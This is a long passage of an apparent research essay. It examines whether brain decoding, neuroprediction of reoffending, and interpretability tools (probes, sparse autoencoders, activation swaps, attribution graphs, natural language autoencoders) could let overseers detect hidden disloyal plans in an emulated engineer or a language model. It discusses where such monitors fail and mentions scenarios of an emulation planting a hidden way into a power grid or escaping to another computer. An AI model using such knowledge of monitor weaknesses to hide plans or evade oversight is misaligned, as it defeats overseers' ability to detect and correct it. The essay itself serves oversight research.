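Once researchers can translate between brains, they can train most of a decoder on people who have spent many hours in the scanner. The image decoder *MindEye2* has a separate first layer for each person, which converts 13,000 to 18,000 voxels into 4,096 numbers, and uses the same remaining layers for everyone. For a new person, the researchers start with shared layers trained on seven others and adjust the whole system using the new person's scans. The volunteers can look at different photographs, because the system learns the alignment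 between brains while it learns to decode.

With one hour of a new person's data, MindEye2 picked the photograph she was looking at from 300 candidates 57 percent of the time, compared with 0.3 percent by chance. With 40 hours, it was right 98 percent of the time. Scans from other volunteers helped a lot when the new person had supplied little data, and helped less as she supplied more.

Stories can also be decoded across people, although the original Texas decoder could not do this. Tang and Huth (2024), in *Semantic decoding across participants and stimulus modalities*, recorded three people and decoded each one using the other two as references. They trained a converter to predict each reference person's voxel activity from that of the person being decoded, then ran the reference person's decoder on the predicted activity. The scores measure similarity of meaning, in standard deviations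 above chance.

| Data from the person being decoded | Score |
|---|---|
| 70 minutes of silent films, plus the other two people's decoders | 8.3 |
| 70 minutes of stories, plus the other two people's decoders | 9.2 |
| 10 hours of stories, with no help from other people | 15.3 |

The silent films worked almost as well as the stories, so the converter could learn to translate word meanings without any data on how the new person's brain responded to words. In their later journal paper, *Semantic language decoding across participants and stimulus modalities* (2025), Tang and Huth also left out data from parts of the new person's brain to imitate an injury, and found that the decoder did not depend on any one region.

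In their 2026 paper, Tang and Huth tested the translation in more detail by using it to predict which 20 of 10,470 words would excite each voxel most. They compared these predictions with those of a model trained on five hours of the person's own data. The two lists could share more than 10 percent of their words, against 0.19 percent by chance. That is well above chance, but 10 percent is only two words in 20.

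Pooling data from several people does not always improve a decoder. *Optimizing fMRI Data Acquisition for Decoding Natural Speech with Limited Participants* compared decoders trained on one person with decoders trained on up to eight, again with a separate first layer for each person. Training on more people helped little or not at all, and it made the decoder worse for some participants, though the researchers think a much larger group might change this. More data from the same person helped a great deal. With about four hours of data per person, the decoders ranked the right passage in the top ten of roughly 2,000 in 6 percent of cases. With 13.5 hours, they did so in 27 percent of cases, and accuracy was still rising.

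For most purposes, then, an emulation's operators would do better to collect more data from the engineer herself, which would be easy. Borrowing a decoder trained on other people would matter for thoughts that she has reason to label falsely. Overseers could train a detector of disloyal plans on other emulated people who had once held such plans and later admitted it, then use functional alignment to apply the detector to her. Tang and Huth's success with silent films is mildly encouraging, since it shows that an alignment can work on a kind of material it was not fitted on. But a film and a story about the same events have a lot in common, and nobody has shown that an alignment based on films also works for intentions.

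### When one brain changes its own code

A decoder can also stop working on the brain it was built for. Driscoll and colleagues tracked individual neurons in the parietal cortex of mice as they ran through a T-shaped maze they had already learned almost perfectly. The places in the maze where each neuron fired gradually shifted. According to *Changes in perceptual sampling contribute to representational drift*, a decoder trained on one day's activity did progressively worse on more distant days, although the mice still ran the maze as well as before.

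Neuroscientists call this representational drift. According to the review *The brain in motion*, it happens over hours to weeks and also affects the hippocampus and areas for touch and movement. *Representations in human primary visual cortex drift over time* reports drift in people.

Some apparent drift may come from changes in behaviour. An animal may look at a different part of the same picture, or be more alert on one day than another. *Contribution of behavioural variability to representational drift* found similar drift even in a brain area whose cells did not reliably respond to the pictures, which suggests that some of the drift is unrelated to how the brain represents pictures. An emulation's operators could largely remove this problem by controlling what the emulated person sees and recording where she looks.

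Some drift doesn't change a decoder's output. For example, if a decoder adds together the activity of two neurons, and one becomes more active by two units while the other becomes less active by two, the sum stays the same. *Stable task information from an unstable neural population* discusses the proposal that the brain keeps its own signals readable by confining drift to combinations of activity that don't affect other areas. The review *Memory engram stability and flexibility* similarly describes studies in which the active neurons changed but the overall structure of the activity persisted. If all drift were like this, a decoder that used the right combinations would keep working indefinitely, but Driscoll's decoders did not.

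Voxels seem more stable than single neurons. The one-hour version of MindEye2 learned only from a person's first visit to the scanner but could still identify photographs from scans on later visits. Each voxel averages over hundreds of thousands of neurons, which may hide much of the drift. An emulation's overseers would gain precision by reading individual neurons, but they might have to update their decoders more often.

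### Copies that start out identical

Two copies of an emulated person made at the same instant have the same neural code, neuron for neuron. A decoder trained on one therefore works on the other without alignment, an advantage over living people, including identical twins. This advantage lasts only until the copies start to have different experiences, and nobody knows how quickly their codes would then diverge.

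Even if the synapses were frozen, the neural code might drift through a mechanism proposed in *Representational drift without synaptic plasticity*.

Operators could measure the change directly. They could train a decoder on the emulated engineer on Monday while she watches a film, then copy her on Friday, show the copy the same film and test Monday's decoder on her responses. If the decoder performs worse, they can treat Monday's engineer and Friday's as two different people and calculate an alignment between them. The copy would remember the film, which would alter some of her responses, so it would be better to show a new film to copies of both the Monday and Friday versions.

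This would repair the decoder only for the kinds of things that appear in films. By Friday, the code for plans might have shifted while dogs and houses were still easy to read, and the test would not reveal the shift. To check the code for plans, the operators would also have to give copies known plans, and an assigned plan might not resemble a real one. If the operators regularly replaced copies with fresh ones from the saved state, as Shulman proposed, the original decoder would stay valid.

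Copies of an emulated brain could supply far more training data than any living person. A volunteer has to be recorded over many visits, and her brain changes between them. Operators could start a thousand copies from one saved state and show each a different hour of film. That would produce a thousand hours of labelled activity, with every recording starting from the same brain state.

### Networks that share weights and features that don't match

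A language model doesn't drift in this way while its weights stay fixed. Thousands of instances of a model may run at once, but they all use the same weights, so a probe (a simple classifier trained on the model's activations) works the same way on each. The instances handle different conversations, though, and a probe may fail on an unfamiliar kind of text.

Units in an artificial network take on their roles somewhat arbitrarily, much as neurons do, so separately trained models differ. If an engineer swaps two units in a layer, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, the network still computes the same function. A layer of only ten units has 3,628,800 such equivalent orderings. Because training starts from random weights, two runs are unlikely to arrive at the same one, and a researcher can't infer what unit 7 does in one model from what unit 7 does in another.

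Systems that need separate decoders may still have similar underlying representations. *Language models align with brain regions that represent concepts across modalities* (2025) cites several studies in which models learned similar representations from different kinds of data, such as text and images. Haxby and colleagues point out that hyperalignment can be applied to artificial networks as well as to brains, so researchers might be able to transfer a probe from one model to another. But two models could have similar distances between concepts without having the same individual features.

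Researchers don't reliably recover the same list of features even from a single model. They often look for features with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to express a model's activations as a sum of a few items from a long list. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two of them on the same layer of Pythia 160M, a small research model. Both trained on the same data in the same order, and each learned 32,768 features. Only their random starting values differed.

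Paulo and Belrose paired the features in the way that gave the highest average similarity. Their measure of similarity was the cosine of the angle between two features' directions, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. A sparse autoencoder has one set of directions for detecting features and another for rebuilding the activations. A feature counted as shared only if its match was the same in both sets, with a cosine of at least 0.7. By this test, 42 percent of the features were shared. For a larger model, Llama 3 8B, 30 percent were shared, using autoencoders with about 131,000 features.

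Some of the unmatched features were meaningful. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, while its best available match in the other list responded to fragments of words, often in foreign languages. On average, though, features that appeared in more of the lists were easier to explain.

The disagreement depends partly on the method. An older design of sparse autoencoder gave more consistent results, and earlier studies of GPT-2 with smaller lists of features found that more than 90 percent matched. Agreement also improved with longer training and fell with longer lists. Another group matched features between neighbouring layers of Google's Gemma 2 models, but Paulo and Belrose learned that all the autoencoders in that collection had started from the same random numbers, which probably made the match look better.

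They conclude that a sparse autoencoder offers one useful way to divide up a model's activity, but that researchers should not treat its output as a complete list of what the model uses. Sparse autoencoders trained on an emulated brain could disagree in the same way, because the disagreement comes from the method and arises even when the system being read is identical.

Overseers could train several autoencoders and pool their features. When Paulo and Belrose trained nine on the Pythia layer, about 35 percent of a typical autoencoder's features appeared in none of the other eight. Together the nine would therefore contain more than 100,000 different features, over three times as many as any one of them. Some of these features probably divide the same content in different ways. Even so, if an overseer finds no feature for a hidden plan in one autoencoder, it may be in another.

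## Predicting violence and reoffending from brain measures

Overseers of an emulated engineer would want to know what she would do if tempted. If nobody has ever tempted her, she may have no thought or plan to decode. Parole boards have a similar problem with prisoners, so some neuroscientists have scanned prisoners before release and then tracked who was rearrested. *Neuroprediction and A.I. in Forensic Psychiatry and Criminal Justice* defines neuroprediction as the use of brain structure or activity to forecast outcomes such as later behaviour, and presents it as a possible way to predict an individual's dispositions.

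### A reaction test in two prisons

Aharoni, Vincent and colleagues (2013), in *Neuroprediction of future rearrest*, followed 96 men after their release from two state prisons in New Mexico. Before release, each man lay in a mobile fMRI scanner while letters flashed on a screen for a quarter of a second each. He had to press a button for every X but not for any K. Because 84 percent of the letters were X's, pressing became a habit, and the men wrongly pressed for a quarter of the K's on average.

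The researchers measured activity in the dorsal anterior cingulate cortex, a region near the front of the brain that becomes more active when people make a mistake. For each man, they compared its activity during wrong and correct presses. They had chosen the exact location in advance from scans of 102 non-offenders, so they could not search the prisoners' brains for whichever spot gave the best result.

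They then checked national, state and county records covering an average of 34.5 months after release. Police had rearrested 53 percent of the men, not counting minor parole and probation violations.

To relate brain activity to the time until rearrest, the group used Cox regression. It models the rate of rearrest at time t, among men whom the police have not yet rearrested, as

h(t) = h₀(t) × exp(β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …)

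where h₀(t) is a baseline rate that everyone shares and the x's are risk factors. If x₁ rises by one unit, the rate is multiplied by exp(β₁), which is called the hazard ratio. A ratio of 1 means no effect.

The hazard ratio for cingulate activity alone was 0.72 (95 percent confidence interval 0.53 to 0.97). After the researchers adjusted for age, psychopathy scores, drug and alcohol problems, and errors on the task, it was 0.51 (0.34 to 0.76), so each additional unit of activity was associated with about half the rate of rearrest. Neither activity in a comparison region elsewhere in the frontal lobe nor the number of errors a man made predicted rearrest, so the scan seemed to provide predictive information that his task performance did not.

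The effect looks smaller when the men are divided into two halves by activity. Police rearrested 60 percent of the half with lower activity and 46 percent of the half with higher activity. Predicting rearrest only for men in the lower half would have been correct for about 57 percent of the men, compared with 53 percent for predicting that all 96 would be rearrested. Aharoni and colleagues doubted that brain measures alone could ever outperform existing risk assessments, though they thought combining the two might do better.

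### Later tests of the cingulate measure

Aharoni's group published its data, so the neuroscientist Russell Poldrack could check how well the measure predicted outcomes for men whose data had not been used to fit the model. A model fitted to 96 men partly reflects chance features of that sample, so it will usually look more accurate on them than on anyone else. Poldrack (2013), in *How well can we predict future criminal acts from fMRI data?*, divided the men into ten groups, fitted the model to nine and tested it on the tenth. He did this for each group in turn and repeated the whole procedure 100 times with different divisions.

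Poldrack scored the forecasts with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the actual outcome, which is 0 for perfect forecasts. A model that gave every man the same forecast scored 0.214. Adding cingulate activity improved the score to 0.207, and then adding age improved it to 0.203. He concluded that the scan provides some information about rearrest, but very little.

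In 2014, Aharoni's group reported the model's AUC, the chance that it gives a higher risk score to a randomly chosen man who reoffends than to one who does not. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect model gives 1. According to Allen's 2021 dissertation, *The Neuroprediction of Recidivism*, the AUC for nonviolent crimes was over 0.75 with the cingulate measure and 0.68 without it. When a reader asked about the new analysis, Poldrack replied that it still did not test predictions on new people.

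In a larger study, *Hemodynamic activity in the limbic system predicts reoffending in women*, Allen, Aharoni and colleagues (2022) gave the same task to 248 women in prison, measured the same spot in the brain and followed them for nearly seven years on average. Cingulate activity again predicted nonviolent felonies, but each extra unit of activity went with a rate of rearrest about 40 percent higher, whereas in men more activity had gone with a lower rate. If a parole board had applied the rule learned from men to these women, using the scan would have made its forecasts worse.

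Allen and colleagues considered whether the women's brain activity reflected anxiety in the scanner, but it was unrelated to their scores on an anxiety questionnaire. The activity did correlate with traits of borderline personality disorder, but those traits could not explain the whole effect. Allen and colleagues also mention that Zijlmans's group did not find the original relationship in a study of 127 young men.

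In a dissertation, Allen also tested the measure on 290 men and described the support for it as modest. The measure helped to predict violent felonies in these men, whereas the clearest result in the original study was for nonviolent felonies.

### Brain age, the amygdala and blood flow

Young people commit more crime than older people, so a brain that looks young for its age might indicate a higher risk. Kiehl, Anderson and colleagues (2018), in *Age of gray matters*, used structural scans of 1,332 male offenders to find 38 patterns of grey matter that vary with age. They then looked for the same patterns in 93 of the men from Aharoni's study. Age in years explained 3 percent of the variation in rearrest, while a few of the brain patterns explained 12.5 to 17 percent.

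However, the researchers chose the patterns that best separated the rearrested men from the others, then tested them on the same 93 men. Even if none of the 38 patterns were related to crime, about two would be expected to differ between the groups at the usual 5 percent significance level. The strongest difference, in the temporal pole and nearby frontal cortex, is too large to dismiss as the largest of 38 chance differences. But the 12.5 and 17 percent figures are almost certainly too high, and Kiehl and colleagues did not report an AUC that would allow a comparison with other methods.

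It is also unclear whether brain age has much to do with violence in particular. *The age of violence* found that violent offenders with psychosis had brains that looked older for their age than those of a control group. But their brains looked no older than those of people with psychosis who had not been violent, so the difference may reflect the illness.

Kiehl and colleagues cite a 2014 study by Pardini's group that linked a smaller amygdala, a brain structure involved in fear and other emotions, to violence over time. According to Allen, a 2019 study by Delfin's group measured resting blood flow in the brains of 44 offenders and found that adding the parietal lobe measurements improved predictions of rearrest.

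Recent reviews list many such differences, some of which conflict. *Evil's Anatomy* reports less grey matter in the frontal and temporal lobes of violent adults, but more in parts of the same lobes in a study of 11-year-old boys. The prefrontal cortex of violent people was less active than usual during moral reasoning and more active during retaliation. *Individual-level deviations from normative brain morphology in violence, psychosis, and psychopathy* notes that results vary between studies and that comparisons of group averages don't account for how much individuals differ.

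A real difference in averages can still be of little use for judging one person. Suppose the amygdala is, on average, half a standard deviation smaller in violent people, which psychologists would call a medium effect. If amygdala size follows a bell curve with the same spread in both groups, a test based on that size has an AUC of only 0.64.

### Comparison with questionnaires and records

Risk assessments that don't use brain scans rely on facts such as a person's age, past arrests and drug use. Allen puts the best accuracies of the most common tools at 63 to 74 percent. *Neuroscience informed risk assessment and management in forensic mental healthcare* gives a similar range, 65 to 75 percent, and reports accuracies of up to 82 percent in some studies that used brain measures.

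The highest figures come from very small groups. Steele, Claus and colleagues (2015), in *Multimodal imaging measures predict rearrest*, combined fMRI with EEG and reached 83 percent with their best model, but they studied only 45 people, all from Aharoni's original sample. Delfin studied 44 offenders.

The table compares AUCs. For the first two rows, the researchers calculated the AUC on the people to whom they had fitted the model.

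| Forecast | Without brain data | With brain data |
|---|---|---|
| Nonviolent rearrest in Aharoni's men, as reported by Allen | 0.68 | Over 0.75 |
| Nonviolent felony rearrest in women, Allen and colleagues | 0.683 | 0.701 |
| Rearrest predicted from health and justice records, tested on 421 new people | 0.67 | Not used |

The last row comes from *Integrated multisystem analysis in a mental health and criminal justice ecosystem*, whose model used information such as age, past arrests, diagnosis and use of medical services. This model performed about as well on new people as the models without brain data did on the people they were fitted to.

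Brain data probably add a little to the prediction. In the larger of the two samples, they added 0.018, so a scan would help rank about two more pairs of women in every hundred correctly. Kiehl and colleagues acknowledge that asking someone's age is far simpler and cheaper than scanning them.

A questionnaire would be less useful to an emulation's overseers than to a parole board. Presumably neither the engineer nor anyone else a power company would consider for the job has convictions or a drug problem. If all the candidates get the same low score, even a little extra information from their brains might be useful, provided it is reliable.

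### Small samples and what counts as an offence

Small studies tend to exaggerate the effects they find. Suppose the true correlation between a brain measure and reoffending is 0.1. With 96 people, a correlation has to reach about 0.2 to be statistically significant, so any study of this size that finds the effect will report it as at least twice as strong as it is. Only about one such study in six would find it. To have an 80 percent chance of finding it, researchers would need about 780 people. If journals mostly publish significant results, the first small studies will report strong correlations and the larger studies that follow will report weaker ones.

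Rearrest is also a poor measure of violence. Some people commit crimes without getting caught, and police sometimes arrest the wrong person. The study of women used only New Mexico records, so it would have missed arrests in other states.

Most of the offences were not violent. Police rearrested only nine of Aharoni's 96 men for violence, too few for the group to analyse separately. Allen and colleagues had 29 violent rearrests among 248 women and also decided against a separate analysis. The nonviolent felonies that the scans predicted best include theft, fraud and drug offences. A measure of impulse control might well help to predict these, but it may be little help in predicting a crime that someone plans for months. A betrayal by an emulated engineer would be more like that planned crime, and good impulse control might even help her to carry it out.

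### When few people will offend

The usefulness of a test also depends on how common the feared act is. Imagine a test with a sensitivity of 75 percent, meaning that it flags three quarters of future offenders, and a specificity of 75 percent, meaning that it clears three quarters of everyone else. This is roughly as good as the better results above. If a fraction b of people will offend, the chance that a flagged person is one of them is

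0.75b / [0.75b + 0.25(1 − b)]

The table shows what happens if overseers test 100,000 people.

| | 1 in 10 will offend | 1 in 1,000 will offend |
|---|---|---|
| Future offenders flagged | 7,500 | 75 |
| Future offenders missed | 2,500 | 25 |
| Other people flagged | 22,500 | 24,975 |
| Chance that a flagged person will offend | 25% | 0.3% |

The test is equally good in both columns, but offenders are so rare in the second that false alarms outnumber correct alarms by 333 to 1. For half of the people flagged there to be offenders, the test would have to clear more than 99.9 percent of non-offenders.

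False alarms were a much smaller problem in Aharoni's study because more than half of the prisoners were rearrested. A company that chose its emulated engineers carefully would hope that far fewer than one in 1,000 would betray it. If it suspended everyone the test flagged, it would lose a quarter of its staff and still miss a quarter of the traitors. It could instead use the test to decide whom to examine more closely, but it would then have 25,000 people to examine. The same arithmetic applies to testing language models for a fault that few of them have.

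### What an emulation would change

An emulation's operators could measure brain activity far more precisely. The women in the study by Allen and colleagues made an average of 8.45 errors during the task, so each woman's score depended on only a few brain responses. Operators could restart the emulated engineer from the same saved state, vary the task slightly and collect a thousand times as many errors. If the noise is independent between errors, this would make the score about 32 times more precise.

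Better measurement would strengthen the prediction to a limited extent. If half of the variation in people's scores is noise, removing it would raise a correlation of 0.10 with reoffending to 0.14. The correlation would still be weak because how someone's brain responds to pressing the wrong button is only loosely related to whether they commit crimes.

Repeating a test has the same limit. If the imaginary test's mistakes were independent, each positive result would triple the odds that the person will offend, and seven in a row would raise the probability from one in 1,000 to 69 percent. With an emulation, the mistakes mostly would not be independent. If a loyal engineer has the kind of cingulate cortex that the test associates with disloyalty, it will flag her all seven times.

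Operators could read every synapse, so they could also look for better predictors than the activity of a whole region. But this would make the problem with Kiehl's 38 patterns much worse. Even if they could match up synapses between different brains, testing all 170 trillion at the usual 5 percent significance level would make about 8.5 trillion appear to predict betrayal if none did. To find the real predictors, they would need a great many examples of people who had betrayed their employers and people who had not.

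Those examples would be scarce. There may be no past case of an emulated engineer leaving herself a hidden way into a power grid, and studying a thousand copies of one loyal engineer would only measure the same disposition a thousand times. A predictor has to be fitted to people whose dispositions differ. Overseers could put copies in staged situations and record what they do, but the predictor would then learn to forecast behavior in those situations, which may differ from behavior in real ones.

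An emulated person's circumstances would also be unlike those of anyone in the existing data. Allen and colleagues stress that crime depends on a person's surroundings as well as her brain. The prisoners returned to ordinary lives in New Mexico, whereas an emulated person could be copied, paused or run at a thousand times normal speed, and might be offered a way to escape her employer by moving to another computer. The cingulate measure had opposite meanings for men and women, even though they took the same test in the same state's prisons, so overseers would have little reason to expect any measure learned from living people to keep its meaning in an emulation.

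## How interpretability methods read a trained network

Neuroprediction relates brain measurements to later behaviour without working out what the brain was computing. Interpretability researchers study the internals of trained networks, mostly to work out what the networks are computing. An emulation's overseers would probably try interpretability methods first, but some depend on features of language models that brains lack.

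### Why one unit rarely stands for one thing

One way to read a network is to label its units one by one. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* describes an attempt to do this for GPT-2, an old language model. GPT-4 wrote a short explanation for each of about 307,000 units, but only 5,203 of the explanations, fewer than 2 percent, captured more than half of the variation in the unit's activity. Many units respond to several unrelated things.

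*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) explains how a layer can represent more concepts, or features, than it has units. A network may represent each feature as a direction in its activations, usually involving many units at once. A layer of two units has room for only two directions at right angles, but it can hold more features if their directions overlap, which is called superposition.

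Suppose a two-unit layer has to represent whether a text mentions keys, storms or invoices. It could use three directions 120 degrees apart: (1, 0) for keys, (−0.5, 0.87) for storms and (−0.5, −0.87) for invoices. The activations are the sum of the directions for whatever the text mentions. To read a feature, the next layer multiplies each activation by the corresponding number in that feature's direction, adds the products and replaces any negative total with zero.

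| The text mentions | Activations | Reading for keys, storms, invoices |
|---|---|---|
| Keys | (1, 0) | 1, 0, 0 |
| Storms | (−0.5, 0.87) | 0, 1, 0 |
| Keys and storms | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| All three | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 |

The first unit's activation changes with all three features, so no single label fits it. The readings are correct when a text mentions one feature, but only half as strong as they should be when it mentions two. A text that mentions all three looks the same as one that mentions none. This matters little if the features are rare. If each feature appears independently in 1 percent of texts, only about 1 percent of the texts that mention any of them mention more than one.

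Elhage's group trained small networks to store five features in two dimensions. A network kept only the two most important features when features were common, but stored extra ones in overlapping directions when they were rare. The group warned that it was very unclear how much of this would generalise to real networks. They also compared it to population codes in neuroscience, in which many neurons together represent one thing. If brains store features in overlapping patterns, a faithful emulation will too, so its overseers could not simply label each neuron with one feature.

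### Probes

A probe needs activations from examples that somebody has already labelled, such as harmless and harmful requests. For a new list of activations h, it gives the probability that the property is present:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·h + b)))

Training sets the weights w and the constant b. In effect, w is the direction that best separates the two groups, so a small overlap between features isn't a problem.

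Probes take little compute and work well. Their main weakness is that each one detects a single property that someone thought of in advance and could find examples of. A probe may also detect information that the network encodes but does not use, as Gurnee and colleagues (2026) mention in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. An overseer who found "access key" in a model's activations would not know whether it affected what the model did next.

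Probes would run on an emulation with little change. The decoder that Haynes's group used to tell adding from subtracting was a kind of probe trained on voxels. But a probe with a weight for each of 86 billion neurons could perfectly fit almost any set of labels by chance. Operators would have to limit the probe to a small region or penalise large weights, and retrain it as the emulated engineer's neural code drifted.

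### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder learns its long list of features from unlabelled activations. An encoder first works out how strongly each feature is present, and a decoder then tries to rebuild the activations from those strengths:

f = ReLU(Eh + c), ĥ = Df + d

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and each column of D is the direction of one feature. Training adjusts E, D, c and d to minimise

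‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₙ)

The first part of the loss is the reconstruction error. The second penalises the total strength of the active features, so the autoencoder learns to describe each activation with only a few features. Increasing the penalty's weight, λ, leaves fewer features active but makes the reconstruction worse. Researchers or another language model then name each feature from the texts that activate it most strongly.

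The penalty can lead an autoencoder to learn features that the network does not use. In the three-feature example, an autoencoder with the correct directions has to turn on both "keys" and "storms" at strength 1 to rebuild (0.5, 0.87), which gives a penalty of 2λ. With a fourth feature pointing at (0.5, 0.87), the penalty would be only λ. If keys and storms often occur together, training will therefore favour a feature for the combination, even though the network has only the two separate features.

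Good scores don't prove success either. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) tested sparse autoencoders on language models with random weights, which had learned nothing. In many settings, the features scored about as well as those from trained models on reconstruction and on how easily a language model could explain them. The features may partly reflect patterns in the text that even a random network preserves. Paulo and Belrose found that feature lists also vary between training runs.

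In 2025, several researchers tested whether sparse autoencoders were better than simpler tools at practical tasks. Kantamneni et al. (2025) used them to build classifiers in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*. These classifiers beat simple methods on some datasets, but adding them to a collection of simple methods gave no consistent improvement. At Google DeepMind, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues tested whether sparse autoencoders could detect harmful intent in kinds of prompts absent from training. Ordinary probes did better, and the team gave fundamental research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

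Later that year, the team went further. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) explained that it had moved away from trying to reverse engineer models completely. It would now choose tasks that stand in for a particular safety goal and measure whether a method helped. One of his examples was Anthropic's work on whether a Claude model recognised that it was being tested, where adding a direction to the activations had worked better than more complex methods.

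These comparisons are a little unfair to sparse autoencoders, because anyone with labelled examples already knows what to look for. The best argument for an unsupervised method is that it might find something nobody thought to label. An overseer would value that ability, but it is harder to measure than accuracy.

Size is the main obstacle to using sparse autoencoders on an emulation. E and D each contain a weight for every pair of a neuron and a feature. With as many features as neurons, each table would have about 7 × 10²¹ entries for a whole brain. For a patch of 100,000 neurons and a million features, the two tables would have 200 billion weights in total, about half as many as Llama 3.1 405B. Operators could therefore analyze the brain patch by patch, though they might miss features spread across several regions. They would also have to convert spikes into firing rates over a time window,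 which would hide any information in the exact timing. To guard against meaningless features, they could repeat the analysis on a copy with shuffled synaptic strengths.

### Swapping and removing activations

Interventions test whether a network uses a feature that another method has found. Researchers choose a direction and a place in the network, change the activations there and compare the output before and after. They can remove a feature, strengthen it, or exchange it for another. If the activations contain amounts c₁ of direction v₁ and c₂ of direction v₂, a swap replaces h with

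h + (c₂ − c₁)v₁ + (c₁ − c₂)v₂

and leaves everything else as it was.

Gurnee's group gave Claude models the unfinished sentence "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The word "spider" appears in neither the sentence nor the answer, but the group found the direction for "spider" active in the middle layers. When they swapped it for the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. On 50 questions with a similar unstated middle step, such swaps produced the intended new answer 54 percent of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5, and 70 percent in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

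Such a result could also occur if the direction for "ant" contained a little of the direction for "6", because the researchers would then have inserted the answer themselves. To test this, Gurnee and colleagues also swapped the answers directly and compared the layers at which each swap worked. Swapping the animals took effect about 17 percent earlier, before the model had computed the number of legs.

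Failed swaps are harder to interpret. In another test, the group swapped one country, month, animal or number for another across 16 kinds of question, such as a country's capital or language. The swaps gave the intended answer in 76 of 192 cases, or 101 when the group doubled the strength of the swaps. They worked best for countries and worst for numbers. The model might do arithmetic without using the directions for number words, or the researchers might have had the wrong directions for numbers. Similarly, if an overseer removed a suspected plan and saw no change in behaviour, the model might not have been using the plan, or the overseer might have removed the wrong directions.

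Operators can easily overwrite variables in an emulation, but a swap might not last. Even in a language model, which passes activations forward through its layers, researchers usually repeat the swap across several layers and words. A brain has loops, so regions that still carry the old pattern could restore it within milliseconds. Operators would have to hold the new pattern in place while the engineer decided. For a pattern of firing rates, they would also have to raise or lower many neurons' voltages and check that the rates changed as intended.

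### Tracing one answer through its features

Attribution graphs combine features and interventions to explain how a model reached a particular answer. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies them to Claude 3.5 Haiku, and its companion paper, *Circuit Tracing*, describes the method in detail.

The researchers first trained a replacement model that uses 30 million features in place of the original model's units. The replacement does not match the original exactly, so for each prompt they added "error nodes" that make up the difference but have no interpretation. They kept the original model's attention, the mechanism that moves information between words, as it had been on that prompt. They then calculated how strongly each active feature raised or lowered every later one, deleted the weak influences and manually grouped features with similar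 meanings.

One prompt was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model correctly completes with "Austin". A model could do this by working out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalling the capital of Texas, or by using a memorised link between Dallas and Austin. The graph contained both routes. Features for "Dallas" activated features for "Texas", which combined with features for "say a capital" to promote "Austin", and "Dallas" also connected directly to "Austin".

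The graph describes the replacement model, so Lindsey's group tested it on the original model. When they suppressed the "Dallas" features, the "Texas" features became weaker, the "say a capital" features hardly changed, and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the "say a capital" features, the model completed the sentence with something other than a capital. When they replaced the "Texas" features with "California" features, which they had found using the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas, the model answered "Sacramento". These results are good evidence for the two-step route, at least on this prompt.

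The group reported satisfying insight on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then the graphs captured only a small part of what the model was doing. The method takes attention as given, so a graph does not explain why the model moved one piece of information and not another. When the important influences run through error nodes, researchers have nothing to interpret. Lindsey and colleagues warn that failing to find a dangerous computation would be only weak evidence that the model was safe, because they could easily have missed it.

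Attribution graphs would be the hardest of these methods to apply to an emulation. A language model calculates each token in a fixed number of layers, so its graph has a beginning and an end. A brain's graph would have loops, and to remove them operators would need a separate copy of every feature for every time step. Half a second of thought takes thousands of steps. Operators would also need a replacement model that behaves like the emulation, and a way to calculate influences through spikes, which have no ordinary gradient. Graphs for short, simple reactions might be possible with longer time steps. Shiu's group did something similar by hand when they traced the fly's grooming response to three inhibitory neurons.

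### Descriptions in ordinary sentences

A list of features still needs an expert to interpret it. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained a language model to describe activations in English. Nobody knows the correct description of an activation, so they needed another way to score the model's attempts. They trained a second model to reconstruct the activation from the description alone. If z is the description of h and R(z) is the reconstruction, training reduces the average of

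‖h − R(z)‖²

Both models start as copies of the one under study. When the researchers started training straight away, the descriptions were nonsense, so they first taught both copies using summaries of the texts that produced the activations. This alone let the pair recover 30 to 40 percent of the variation in the activations, and further training raised that to 60 to 80 percent.

The method helped explain why an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in other languages. In one case where it replied in Russian, the descriptions mentioned Russian long before the reply, and before anything in the message plausibly suggested it. The researchers suspected faulty training data, and they found examples in which someone had translated the question into English but not the answer. They probably would not have thought to train a probe that could discover this.

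The descriptions also contain invented claims. For instance, when the model under study was reading about Korean history, a description might name a source that the text never mentioned. Claims about the general theme were more reliable than claims about details, and a claim was more likely to be true if it recurred in the descriptions of several neighbouring words. Researchers can catch an invented quotation, but not an invented motive, by checking the text. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) therefore recommends reading descriptions for their themes and confirming anything important with another method.

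The describing model is itself a large network that nobody fully understands, and its descriptions might be plausible guesses about what the first model was doing rather than readings of its activations. The reconstruction score discourages this, since a wrong guess should make the activation harder to rebuild. When the researchers deleted claims one at a time, deleting true claims hurt the reconstruction more on average than deleting false ones, but the difference was too noisy to show whether any single claim was true. The activations might also contain information that the describing model cannot express in words.

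The method also takes a lot of computation. Describing each activation takes about 500 tokens, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to describe every token in a text longer than about 10,000 tokens.

Operators of an emulation would need a different starting point. A language model can already describe its own activations to some extent, and researchers can insert an activation into its input in place of a word, but nobody can give a person a brain recording this way. The operators would have to build both parts from ordinary language models, starting with brain recordings labelled with what the engineer sees, hears and says. The part that turns text back into brain activity would be an encoding model, much like the one in the Texas story decoder.

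After that, training could continue on recordings without labels, including those of private thoughts. This would help because labelled private thoughts are scarce. But the score rewards descriptions of whatever accounts for most of the activity. In a brain, that might be the engineer's posture, her breathing and the screen in front of her, so the descriptions could omit a plan that occupied few neurons. Operators could reduce this problem by excluding sensory and motor regions, but they might also exclude part of the plan.

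### Words that a model is ready to use

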